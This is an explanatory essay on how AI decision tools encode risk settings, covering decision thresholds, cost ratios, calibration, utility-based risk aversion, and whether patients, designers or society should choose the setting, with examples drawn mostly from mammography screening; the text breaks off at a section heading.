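# Making the risk parameters of AI decision tools transparent and letting users adjust them

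## What a risk setting is and where it sits in an AI tool

An AI decision tool is a program that uses data about a case to recommend or take an action. Hospitals use such tools to read mammograms, lenders use them to screen applicants, and self-driving cars use them to choose a speed. The outcome is always partly unknown, so every tool makes mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. A *risk setting* is any number or rule in the tool that determines how it weighs possible mistakes, losses and gains against each other. Every tool has at least one, even if nobody remembers choosing it.

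Reasonable people disagree about what the setting should be. Often the developer picks it, and the people affected rarely know. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) writes that patients seldom have access to the preferences behind a medical AI system's advice, and that most people may not understand how those preferences differ from the facts the system uses.

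### A probability and a judgment

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the user guide for the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, estimating probabilities, and a decision problem, acting on them. It illustrates the division with two questions: "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Should I take an umbrella?" Two people can agree that the chance of rain is 30% and still act differently, because one of them is wearing a suit and has more reason to stay dry. Weather records can show that a forecaster's probabilities are off, but not that getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces the same division in medicine to the decision analysts of the 1950s, who, with their successors, worked to separate the chance of an event from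 its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is.

A tool that prints only "recommend" or "do not recommend" combines the estimated probability with the threshold for acting on it, and the reader cannot separate them. For example, "no recall" on a mammogram might mean that cancer is very unlikely, or that cancer is a real possibility but someone set a high threshold for calling women back.

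Google's mammography system computes a score for each suspicious region, takes the highest as the score for the case, and compares it with a cut-off. The radiologist sees "normal" or "abnormal", with boxes around the regions that passed the cut-off, but no scores. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the system on records of 50,000 women from two British screening centers, using it in place of the second of the two people who normally read each image. Google chose a separate cut-off for each center, using 10,000 of that center's cases, to suit the local recall rate. The research team had agreed the rules for this choice in advance, balancing the need to catch cancers against avoiding false alarms in healthy women and limiting the number of cases that go to a further round of reading. Warren and colleagues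 acknowledge that other rules would have produced another cut-off, and they expect a center's own staff to agree on the cut-off in live use. Although people chose the cut-offs with some care, a radiologist who reads "normal" cannot tell whether the case fell just below the cut-off or far below it.

### The cost ratio and the decision threshold

When a tool chooses between acting and not acting, the judgment can be expressed as one number. A *false positive* is acting unnecessarily, such as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. A *false negative* is failing to act when action was needed, such as sending a woman with cancer home. Let C_FP and C_FN be the harms from these two mistakes, measured in the same unit, and assume for now that correct decisions do no harm. Let p be the probability of cancer.

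Recalling the woman is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving her alone is a mistake only if she has cancer, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Recall is the better choice, or at least as good, when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the tool recommends action. The unit of cost cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. If the ratio is k, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k).

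Take a woman whose probability of cancer is 3%, and count costs in units of one unneeded recall:

| | A missed cancer is 49 times as bad | A missed cancer is 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2% | 5% |
| Expected cost of recall | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Expected cost of no recall | 1.47 | 0.57 |
| Advice | Recall | No recall |

She gets opposite advice from the same image and the same probability. Neither column contains an error.

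These ratios are close to ones in use. The American College of Radiology's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) advises follow-up for breast findings with up to a 2% likelihood of cancer and a tissue diagnosis above that. By the formula, a 2% threshold means a ratio of 49 to 1. However, the form covers biopsy, not screening recall. The alternative to biopsy is follow-up imaging some months later, so the ratio compares a delayed diagnosis with an unneeded biopsy.

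A Dutch study of recall, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues' *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), had 21 radiologists score how suspicious each mammogram looked during their normal work, then followed the women for two years. The radiologists recommended recall in 2.26% of 40,829 readings. Raising that rate by half a percentage point, or five women per 1,000, would find an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, and lowering it by the same amount would find 0.27 fewer. The next five women in line for recall therefore each have about a 2.8% risk of cancer, and the last five recalled about 5.4%. The radiologists' threshold falls somewhere between those figures, which corresponds to treating a missed cancer as very roughly 18 to 35 times as bad as a false alarm. (The average risk among recalled women is much higher, since about a quarter of all readings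 that led to a recall recommendation involved cancer.) Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the present rate optimizes the trade-off, because the gain in cancers found levels off beyond it. But whether a 2.8% chance of cancer justifies a recall depends on how heavily one weighs missed cancers against false alarms, which the leveling-off cannot determine. They acknowledge that the number of false alarms people accept per extra cancer varies, with recall rates differing widely between countries.

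Threshold reasoning entered clinical practice well before AI. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer used the benefits and risks of a test and a treatment to derive two probabilities of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower probability, and should treat without further testing above the higher one.

The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is easy to drop. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, do so for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Their unit is the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They put this at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumor and 0 for leaving a benign tumor alone. With C_TP and C_TN for the costs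 of the two correct decisions, the threshold becomes

(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN) = 5 / (5 + 95 − 15) ≈ 6%.

The relevant number is how much worse a missed cancer is than a detected one, which here is 80, or sixteen times the figure for needless surgery. Putting the raw 95 into the short formula would have given 5%.

The choice of threshold changes how well the model appears to perform. At 6%, ADNEX misses 2 of every 100 cancers and flags 39 of every 100 benign tumors. At 50%, it misses 24 of every 100 cancers and flags 10 of every 100 benign tumors. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) depends on the threshold, which is not part of the model. They also doubt that any one threshold is right everywhere. Where waiting lists are long, false positives do more harm because each one delays somebody who needs care. One American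 guideline body lowered the treatment threshold for preventing heart disease in 2013, and another later raised it.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, scientists can report its probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

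Jeffrey's reply is roughly the case for showing users the probability. But Rudner had anticipated it, arguing that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. An example from Yu and colleagues supports Rudner. Doctors estimate kidney function with a simple equation, and until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it for whether the patient was Black, to make it more accurate. Critics objected that the adjustment could delay access to transplants, and a national task force eventually backed a new equation without race, to balance performance and equity. That dispute was about the estimate itself, before anyone applied a threshold to it. Separating probability from judgment makes most of the values visible, but some remain in the estimate.

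### Calibration

The threshold formula uses p as given, which is safe only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. In an example from Wynants and colleagues, one should expect to find 30 malignancies among 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30%.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated but useless, while a model that ranks patients very well can still give inaccurate risks. ADNEX shows signs of the second problem. For a calibrated model, a cut-off of 50% minimizes the total number of mistakes, since that goal treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the dataset that Wynants and colleagues used, the cut-off that minimized mistakes was 31%. Their figures for the two cut-offs imply that roughly six in ten of the patients with predicted risks between 31%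 and 50% had cancer, so the predicted risks in that range were too low.

Poor calibration has the same effect as an unintended change to the risk setting. If a model's outputs are half the true risk, a 5% threshold on the output is really a 10% threshold on true risk, and the cost ratio falls from 19 to 9. Some scores are also not probabilities. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025) reports that mammography tools commonly grade images from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. A score of 23 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 23% chance of cancer.

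### The curvature of a utility function

A cost ratio is enough when there are only two ways to be wrong. Many decisions have a range of outcomes, such as amounts of money gained or lost. For these, the tool needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The tool can then compare options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The shape of the function represents the *risk attitude*, which is how willing a person or a tool is to accept uncertainty about outcomes in return for a better average outcome.

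Paté-Cornell uses the standard measure of that shape. For a utility function U and an outcome x, the risk-aversion coefficient is

−U''(x) / U'(x).

U' is the slope of U, the utility added by one more dollar, and U'' is how fast that slope changes. If every dollar adds the same utility, U is a straight line, the coefficient is zero, and only the average payoff matters. If each further dollar adds less than the one before, the coefficient is positive and the tool will give up some average gain for more certainty. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary scale of utility, so doubling every utility number doesn't change the coefficient.

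Exponential utility, U(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), is convenient because its coefficient is the same everywhere, namely a. Consider an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $500. The average result is a gain of $250. The *certain equivalent* is the sure amount that has the same utility as the gamble, and for exponential utility it is

−(1/a) × ln(0.5 × e^(−1000a) + 0.5 × e^(500a)).

With a = 0.0005 per dollar, the certain equivalent is about +$113, so the tool recommends the gamble. With a = 0.001, it is about −$8, and the tool advises against it. The advice changes at roughly a = 0.00096. Few users would have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.0005 and 0.001, and the coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the stakes. At 0.001, the tool would still recommend a gamble with a tenth of the stakes ($100 against $50), which has a certain equivalent of about $22 and an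 average of $25.

Risk aversion also changes the cost ratio. If a false negative loses $19,000 and a false positive loses $1,000, the ratio in dollars is 19 and the threshold is 5%. Under exponential utility with a = 0.00005, the larger loss counts about 31 times as much as the smaller one, and the threshold drops to about 3%. Wynants and colleagues similarly suggest, in their ovarian example, that a risk-averse person might want a threshold as low as 1%. Anyone who states a cost ratio should therefore say whether the costs are raw amounts or already include an attitude to risk, since otherwise a tool may adjust for risk aversion twice.

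A tool can also put extra weight directly on the worst outcomes. For example, it can rank options by *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average result in, say, the worst 20% of cases.

All of these settings differ from the weights people place on different goods. Two patients may agree that one year in full health is worth two years with severe side effects. That exchange rate between quality and length of life applies even if both futures are certain. The same two patients may still differ in their attitude to risk, so that one prefers five good years for sure and the other prefers a treatment with even odds of ten good years or one. Paté-Cornell treats trade-offs among attributes and risk attitude as separate dimensions of preference, then converts everything to dollars so that one utility function is enough. The ADNEX costs also contain a conversion, which is easy to overlook,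 because they add deaths and cases of severe illness together with equal weight. Someone who rejects that equivalence could end up with a different threshold while having the same attitude to risk.

### Where the setting sits

The easiest setting to find is an explicit parameter. A scikit-learn credit-scoring example stores the costs in a small table in the code: −1 for rejecting a good borrower and −5 for accepting a bad one. A reader can work out from this 5-to-1 ratio that a calibrated model should flag applicants once their default risk reaches about 17%.

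More often there is only a cut-off, and the ratio behind it is unstated. The default in scikit-learn is 0.5, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. Its guide says this is not ideal for most uses, and gives an insurance example in which the best cut-off for the business was around 0.02. Statistical rules for choosing a cut-off also contain unstated assumptions. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), the researchers chose a cut-off of 23 because it maximized the Youden index, which adds the share of cancers caught to the share of healthy women correctly left unflagged. With about six cancers per 1,000 women in their data, giving the two shares equal weight makes one missed cancer as bad as about 150 false alarms. That is several times the ratio implied by the Dutch radiologists' practice, although a flag that a human then reviews is less serious than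 a recall. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear how to set the cut-off for tools that remove low-risk mammograms from the radiologist's pile.

A developer can also build in the risk setting during training. Training adjusts a model to shrink its *loss*, a number for how wrong its outputs are, and the developer can make each missed cancer count 19 times in that number. If the model fits well, a true probability p then comes out as 19p / (19p + 1 − p). A woman at 5% gets a score of 50%, and a woman at 3% gets 37%. A cut-off of 50% on this score is therefore equivalent to a 5% threshold on true risk. If a hospital doesn't know this and lowers the cut-off to 5%, because it too thinks missed cancers are 19 times as bad, it will recall women at a true risk of about 0.3%. Elkan (2001),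 in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that a developer can get a similar effect by changing the proportion of negative cases in the training data. He argued that this changes little for the standard methods he examined, so he recommended against it for those methods and advised accounting for the relative harm of errors afterwards, using the model's probability estimates.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the risk setting comes from the *reward*, the points the system receives for what happens. Suppose a driving program loses 100 points for a collision and gains one for each minute it saves. To maximize its average score, it should accept up to a 1% chance of a collision to save a minute. Few people would approve that trade-off if it were written out, but it is easy to miss in the numbers 100 and 1. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm,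 Michel and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on such systems long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions. Under a reward like that, a near miss loses no points. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found faulty rewards so common that they developed eight sanity checks and applied them to the rewards in earlier driving research.

In language models the setting is harder to locate. After a model learns to predict text, developers commonly have people rank alternative answers and train the model toward the kind that ranks higher. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI's early InstructGPT model relied on about 40 contractors for this feedback. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer to one that recommends seeing a doctor, the model will drift toward confident answers, and so toward failing to recommend a doctor when one is needed.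 The resulting trade-off between one kind of mistake and another is spread over billions of parameters rather than set in a line of code.

The prompt, the written instructions a user or company gives the model, can then shift the balance again. To show how far a prompt can steer the values in a recommendation about the same patient, Yu and colleagues put one case to GPT-4 in the roles of physician, insurance company and parents. The patient was a 14-year-old boy of short stature, for whom growth hormone is a controversial treatment. A hospital that writes "missing a serious illness is much worse than ordering an unneeded test" into its instructions has expressed a risk setting in words instead of a number.

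## Deciding who should choose the risk setting

A hospital that writes such an instruction into a prompt has chosen a risk setting for every patient the model advises. The developer, the treating doctor, each patient, or a public body could have made that choice instead. A designer has to settle who chooses before anything else, because the answer determines what to build. If patients choose, the tool needs a way to record what they want. If a national screening program chooses, publishing the threshold and the reasons for it may be enough.

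### The case for the patient

In breast screening, the patient bears the harm of both kinds of mistake, an unneeded biopsy and a late diagnosis. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue that no single threshold can therefore suit everyone. They describe three ways to design the software. It can hide the probability of cancer and apply a built-in threshold, show the clinician the probability, or combine the probability with information about the patient's values to make a recommendation for her. They reject the first because a programmer who picks one threshold for all patients overrides each patient's own view of how bad the two mistakes are.

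They then lay out six pathways from screening to decision:

| Pathway | Does anyone record the patient's values? | What the AI supplies | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A probability | Makes a recommendation to fit the patient's values |
| B | Yes | A recommendation to fit the patient's values | Accepts or overturns it |
| C | No | A probability | Makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values |
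| D | No | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Accepts or overturns it |
| E | No | A decision from a fixed threshold | None |
| F | Yes | A decision to fit the patient's values | None |

Birch and colleagues favor pathways A and B, the only two that use the patient's values and keep a clinician involved. In pathway C, the clinician sees the probability but still has to guess how the patient weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, so disclosing the probability is not enough. Google's mammography system, as the British researchers tested it, is closest to pathway D.

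The thresholds used to illustrate this proposal are a poor guide to real ones. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the proposal from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, suggests a threshold of 90% or more for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the formula in the first section, a 90% threshold treats an unneeded recall as nine times as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients would accept. The Dutch radiologists' threshold was between 2.8% and 5.4%, and their figures imply that fewer than ten women in 1,000 have a risk in that range. If patients' thresholds varied only within that range, asking about their values would change the advice for very few of them. It might matter a great deal to those few, but a hospital should estimate how many there are before it builds pathway A or B.

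In *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI in cancer screening*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2021) questioned members of groups affiliated with Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Most were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the image. Most also worried that a reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their image from them, or handle that uncertainty without considering their values. Only this last concern bears on thresholds, and it does so indirectly, because a patient can object to having her values ignored without wanting to set the threshold herself. Members of advocacy groups have also probably thought harder about their care than most women who attend screening.

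A more recent survey, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publicized, found that fewer than 5% of respondents were comfortable with AI alone interpreting their screening mammogram. People with more than a college degree, or who said they knew more about AI, were twice as likely to accept its involvement. The survey is good evidence against pathways E and F for now, but it concerns who reads the image, and a human reader can apply a fixed threshold as rigidly as a machine.

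### Testing the mammogram case

Paté-Cornell makes a similar argument from decision analysis and applies it well beyond medicine. She holds that there is no "right" risk attitude, and that the one built into a system may not match that of the person it advises, for several reasons. The analyst who builds the system may not know who will use it. The system may serve a group whose members differ. Or its advice may reflect choices that a crowd made in the past, in different circumstances.

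She therefore asks for systems that disclose their risk attitude and, where the situation requires it, let people adjust it when they make the decision. The timing matters because attitudes change. In one of her examples, the skipper of a racing yacht can specify a risk attitude before the start but may want a different one once the competitors do something unexpected. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, her related article in the journal *Risk Analysis* raises the prior question of how to identify the attitude a tool implies.

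In her medical example, a woman's mammogram was essentially negative, apart from a minor problem with the imaging. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still slightly unclear, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. Paté-Cornell describes the system as risk averse and says it apparently relied on the risk in the general population. The patient thought she was less risk averse than the system. She also knew her own health and family history, and got a second medical opinion. She declined the surgery. She was still free of cancer twenty-five years later, and Paté-Cornell concludes that her decision "turned out to be the right one."

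The outcome does not show this. If women in her position had, say, a 3% risk of cancer, 97 of every 100 who declined would turn out not to have had it, whether or not declining was wise. If one of them regarded a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as an unneeded operation, her threshold would be 2%, so by her own standards she should have had the test, even though she would almost certainly have been fine without it. The good outcome is also weak evidence of how large the risk was, since it had a 99% chance of happening if the risk was 1% and a 95% chance if the risk was 5%. Another woman who made the same choice with the same information and preferences, and then developed cancer, would have decided just as well.

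If there is no right risk attitude, the decision can only be right if it fitted what the patient knew and wanted when she made it. By that standard she may well have chosen correctly, because she had reasons to think her risk was lower than the system assumed, and she disliked the prospect of infection and a painful recovery.

Those are two separate disagreements with the system. Her family history should change the probability, and her feelings about surgery should change how the system weighs the possible outcomes. A control for caution alone would not have been enough, because she might have turned it down to compensate for a probability she thought too high, and the setting would then have been wrong for her next decision. So the example supports disclosing both the probability and the setting more than it supports the claim that patients who override a tool tend to be right.

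### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two models of AI agents, which are systems that take complex actions with little supervision. A *proxy* represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude, much as an executor carries out the wishes of the person who wrote the will. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to a good result, and its developer sets or limits its risk attitude. The paper draws on relationships between professionals and the people they serve. Financial advisers, for example, do not usually let clients control every investment, and doctors need not order every test an anxious patient wants.

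The choice between the tool and the proxy depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters. Suppose you are cautious and discover that your financial adviser bet your retirement savings on something that could have wiped them out. The bet paid off, leaving you with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If your caution was only a strategy for having enough money, you have lost nothing, which favors the tool. If you also care about not being exposed to such risks, you have lost something even though the bet paid off, which favors the proxy.

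The case for the proxy model is stronger when the system acts in the user's name. An assistant that writes someone's emails and arranges their meetings misrepresents them if it takes chances they would never take. Clatterbuck and colleagues also expect users to trust a system more if it handles risk as they would.

The best argument for the tool model is that people's attitudes to single choices can defeat their longer-term aims. Someone who picks the safest option for every investment will very likely have less at retirement, and the same person may be just as cautious about being poor in old age. A proxy would have to decide which of these two attitudes to copy. Developers can also test a tool that has a fixed attitude and publish its record, which is harder when every user's copy behaves differently. Some attitudes are also unreasonable, such as a driver's wish to go 30 miles an hour over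 the speed limit.

One compromise is to let users choose from a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for three model portfolios between 1970 and 2014. In the conservative one, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 and the largest loss was 14%. In the aggressive one, it grew to about $892,000 and the largest loss was 44%. Savers can choose between these without knowing what a utility function is, and the experts who drew up the menu left out a portfolio made up entirely of stocks. Other compromises are to copy the user's attitude to risk but exclude extreme attitudes, to start from a default that shifts partway toward the user's attitude, or to use the attitude typical of the user's demographic group. The developer can give users still less control by fixing one attitude for each kind of task, or one for everything.

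The more people differ in their attitudes to risk, the less well a single setting serves them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economists Holt and Laury asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries. Depending on the conditions, 56–81% were risk averse, 13–29% were risk neutral and 6–15% preferred risk. A tool that maximizes the average result would therefore have suited fewer than a third of them. These choices were about money, though, so they do not show how much patients differ about biopsies.

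A tool also needs a default setting if some of its users don't choose one, so the developer or a professional body has to pick that default even when the tool is built for personal control. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without working belts, but doesn't need permission to have the belts repaired and arrive late, even if every passenger would rather have taken the risk.

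Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats exposing people to a loss as worse than depriving them of a gain, which presupposes risk aversion. A client whose adviser was too timid also has a real complaint. In medicine, it is often unclear which option is the cautious one. Paté-Cornell calls the system that recommended surgery risk averse, but a patient who fears complications would call it reckless. A cautious default therefore has to specify which mistake it is meant to avoid.

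### The moral proxy problem

A developer chooses for all users at once, rather than for one user at a time as described so far, and this changes the calculation. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) bases a dilemma on this difference.

Thoma starts from the idea that a machine which makes decisions but cannot bear moral responsibility for them acts on behalf of some human. She calls such a machine a *moral proxy*. It could be a proxy for a *low-level agent*, such as the individual user or the person who used to make this kind of decision, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many machines at once. She argues that the choice between them matters in practice when outcomes are uncertain, because a reasonable response to one case may not be a reasonable response to a thousand like it.

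Suppose a rescue center has one team and two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks that a human coordinator who sends the team to the first accident is neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such cases in advance, making the same choice in each, and the outcomes are independent. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average and has well under a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the safe option now looks unreasonably cautious for the designer.

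The gamble in the first section, with even chances of winning $1,000 and losing $500, works the same way. A single user has a 50% chance of losing, and one who is risk-averse enough to value the gamble at slightly less than nothing will decline it. If 100 such users each take an independent gamble, they lose money as a group only if 33 or fewer of them win, because 33 wins bring in $33,000 and 67 losses cost $33,500. The probability of a group loss is about 0.04%, and on average the group gains $25,000. So a designer who looks at the total may want the tool to accept a gamble that each of these cautious users would decline.

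Thoma points out that the usual way of building such systems implicitly leaves the choice of risk setting to the designer. Engineers specify a goal, then program or train the system to maximize how well it achieves that goal on average, so the system is only as cautious as the goal makes it. In a seminar talk on the same subject, Thoma adds that people who want users to control a machine's ethical settings should also want them to control its risk aversion, but usually overlook this.

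### When the total is a bad guide

The group is nearly certain to gain overall, but that doesn't help the users, about half of them, who each lose $500 and get nothing from the winners. Thoma acknowledges that a design imposed on users doesn't change any individual's possible outcomes or their probabilities, so a risk-averse user would not endorse it.

This would change if the 100 users agreed to split the total equally. Each would get $250 on average, with little variation. For a user with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.001, the single gamble is worth about −$8 and a one-hundredth share of the pool is worth about $247, so the same cautious user should refuse the gamble but accept the share. A company that defends a bold setting by its total results should therefore be asked whether it shares those results, for example by compensating users who lose.

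The rescue case needs no such payments, even though its arithmetic is identical. Someone who knows only that she will be one of the four people in the two accidents has a 1 in 4 chance of rescue if the team always goes to the first accident, and a 3 in 8 chance if it always goes to the second. The coordinator faces a greater risk of saving nobody under the second policy, but the coordinator's discomfort is a weak reason to save fewer people. In the gamble, the user who dislikes the risk also bears it. Whether the person who dislikes the risk also bears it seems to be a better guide to who should choose the setting than the number of cases a designer controls.

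The calculation also assumes independent outcomes. If a single coin toss decided all 100 gambles, the group would have a 50% chance of losing $50,000. The chance of a loss can be nearly as high when outcomes are only partly dependent. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each user wins with a probability of 70% in a good year and 30% in a bad one. Each user still has a 50% chance of winning overall, but the group has about a 39% chance of losing money. Adding users raises that chance, because the average user loses $50 in a bad year and a larger group comes closer to that average. Investments carry this risk because one crash affects everybody. AI tools can themselves create dependence when thousands of copies make the same error, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated with one another.

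Even when outcomes are independent, the bolder option is only likely to produce a better total if it has a clear advantage. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the second accident offers a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 on average. Over 100 cases, the bolder policy has nearly an even chance of doing worse than the safe one. It would take roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance below 1%.

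One person can also pool outcomes over time. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, which many people would decline once but accept 100 times. The average gain is $125 per bet, and the chance of being behind after 100 bets is about 7%. If an AI agent makes hundreds of small purchases for the same user, that user has good reason to want it to be less cautious about each one than they would be about a single purchase, provided they have enough money to absorb early losses. A decision about surgery can't be pooled this way because it isn't one of a long series.

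Thoma finds drawbacks in both options and does not choose between them. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement, but where outcomes are independent it almost certainly produces a worse total, which designers and regulators would have to accept. Letting designers decide improves the total, but it gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and users must live with results they would not have chosen. She also does not think users and designers can simply share the decision, because they first have to agree on whether they are deciding about one case or all of them.

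Society could also choose the setting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate them. It rejects matching the system to the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. For a screening program, patients, clinicians and the public would agree on a threshold. That threshold would have more legitimacy than one a programmer chose, but a patient who disagrees with it would still get a setting that other people chose.

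### People without settled preferences

All of this assumes that users have a risk attitude to consult. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) argue that in many clinical settings patients may lack well-formed preferences about the outcomes of treatment. Looking at what similar people chose is little help, since it assumes that those people chose well. Giving the machine an expert's preferences removes the differences between patients that the tool was supposed to respect. They conclude that clinicians will keep an important role in helping patients work out what they want. This is the best argument for involving a professional, and it supports a conversation between doctor and patient, because a doctor who sets the threshold without asking the patient imposes a preference just as the developer would.

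Some choices stay open even after a good conversation. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses *hard choices*, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Philosophers who accept this possibility say the options are *on a par*. One example is choosing between a career as a physician and one as a philosopher. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for one would settle the matter, but for many people it would not. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger says a person can *commit* to one option, which creates a new reason to prefer it, or *drift* into one without endorsing it.

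A system that learns preferences from behavior cannot easily detect this. Someone who commits to playing tennis rather than soccer will choose tennis next time, as if they had always preferred it. Someone who drifts may switch between the two and look indifferent. Villiger worries that the system will then treat the question as settled and take away a decision that the person should have made. He suggests programming AI to flag choices in which different kinds of value conflict and neither dominates. Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists, and some instead explain hard choices by ignorance, vagueness or values that cannot be compared. Designers can allow for the fact that a past choice is not always evidence of a stable setting without resolving that debate.

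For example, a patient might be unable to say whether a missed cancer is 19 or 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts her threshold between 2% and 5%. If her risk is 1% or 8%, the tool can still make a recommendation, because every ratio in her range leads to the same advice. If her risk is 3%, the tool can report that her answers support either option and leave the decision to her and her doctor.

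### A test for designers

Three questions will settle most cases. The first is who bears the loss when the tool is wrong. A user has a strong claim to choose when the losses are their own, and a much weaker one when the losses fall on others. The second is how much the people who bear the losses differ in their attitudes to risk, and whether those differences would change the advice often enough to matter. If they wouldn't, a good default will serve nearly everyone. The third is whether outcomes are pooled, which requires that they are largely independent and that gains make up for losses to the same people.

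| Decision | Who bears the loss | Do attitudes differ? | Are outcomes pooled? | Who should choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after a mammogram | The patient | Probably, but it affects few borderline cases | No | The patient with a clinician, starting from the program's default |
| Investing retirement savings | The saver | Yes | Partly over time, but a crash hits all savers | The saver, from a menu with limits |
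| Which of 10,000 machines to service | The company that owns them | Hardly relevant | Yes, unless one fault affects them all | The company, for all machines together |
| Where to send a rescue team | The people in danger | Perhaps, but nobody can ask them in time | Yes, in lives saved | A public authority, under a published rule |

Sometimes the answers conflict. A patient who wants a biopsy at a 0.5% risk bears the discomfort herself, but where appointments are scarce she also delays the biopsy of someone whose risk is 10%. The screening program then has a reason to set a minimum risk for biopsy, and patients can still choose their own thresholds above it.

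## Finding and disclosing the setting a tool already has

Most hospitals and companies start with a tool that already has a risk setting. They need to know what it is before they can accept it, publish it or ask for a different one. They can calculate it with one line of arithmetic if the vendor documents the cut-off. If the tool is a language model that gives advice in prose, they have to estimate the setting from its answers to hundreds of test questions, and the result is less precise.

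### Working back from the cut-off

A cost ratio of k gives a decision threshold of 1 / (1 + k). Run backward, the same formula gives the ratio implied by a threshold t:

k = (1 − t) / t.

A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9 to 1. If ten people each have exactly a 10% risk, the tool flags all ten, but on average only one has the disease, so it raises nine false alarms for each case it catches. A threshold of 70% implies a ratio of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 to 1, so a false alarm counts for more than twice as much as a miss. That weighting would be strange in cancer screening, but it might be reasonable for a bank's tool that closes accounts on suspicion of fraud.

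This again requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a tool flags patients who score at least 70 out of 100, and the buyer reads this as a 70% risk, which would imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss. The hospital then checks its records and finds that only 20% of patients with scores close to 70 had the disease. The real threshold is therefore 20%, which implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. This check works even for a score that nobody meant as a probability, provided that higher scores go with higher risk. It requires follow-up of patients just below the cut-off, whose disease may otherwise go unrecorded because nobody looked for it.

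Some vendors show scores but not the cut-off. Users can still estimate it, because it lies between the highest score the tool did not flag and the lowest score it flagged.

An implied ratio describes how a tool behaves, and may not match anyone's view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The cut-off may be a software default, or the clinic may have raised it until its staff could handle the number of flagged patients. A clinic that sets its cut-off at 15% for lack of staff acts as if a miss were less than six times as bad as a false alarm, whatever its doctors think. The ratio is still worth working out, because it shows what the staff shortage implies about how much a missed patient matters.

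### Inferring values from clinical choices

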